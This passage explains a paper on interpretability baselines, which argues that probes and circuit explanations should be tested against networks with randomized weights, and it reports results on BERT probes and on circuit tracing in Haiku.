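All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest doesn't single one out, because the two one-unit circuits are the same size and the network treats A and B alike. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn rules out both one-unit circuits. More tests of this kind can only reduce the number of perfect surrogates. In a large network, however, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the candidates. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the surrogates that fit instead of presenting one as the mechanism.

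People with different purposes can still choose different questions, and the paper accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for everyone. But once they fix the questions, the allowed surrogates and the measure of error, the network determines which surrogate is best.

### Explanations of untrained networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The equivalent test for an explanation method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

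*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this for probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property of a text from a network's internal activity. If a probe predicts well, researchers may conclude that the network has learned to represent the property. The paper compares the score for the trained network with scores for $B$ randomized copies:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

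With 100 randomized copies, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.01. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the randomized copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, gave distinguishable results only at the middle layers.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the network's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed it. Passing that representation through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on it slightly, and by the last layers their advantage over random ones was clear. The network had learned something about geography in those layers, but much less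 than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Information in the words can survive random processing, and a probe can find it whether or not the network uses it.

These experiments did not test circuit tracing, and some of its results would be hard to reproduce in a random network. A randomized copy of Haiku would not name Austin, or switch to Sacramento when someone replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California. The readable labels are weaker evidence. The paper cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders, a related method for finding readable units, produced apparently meaningful units from random transformers. A fair test would train replacement units on a randomized copy of Haiku and measure how well the graphs predict the effects of switching units off. If the correlation were also close to 0.72, it would be poor evidence that the graphs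 capture anything Haiku has learned.
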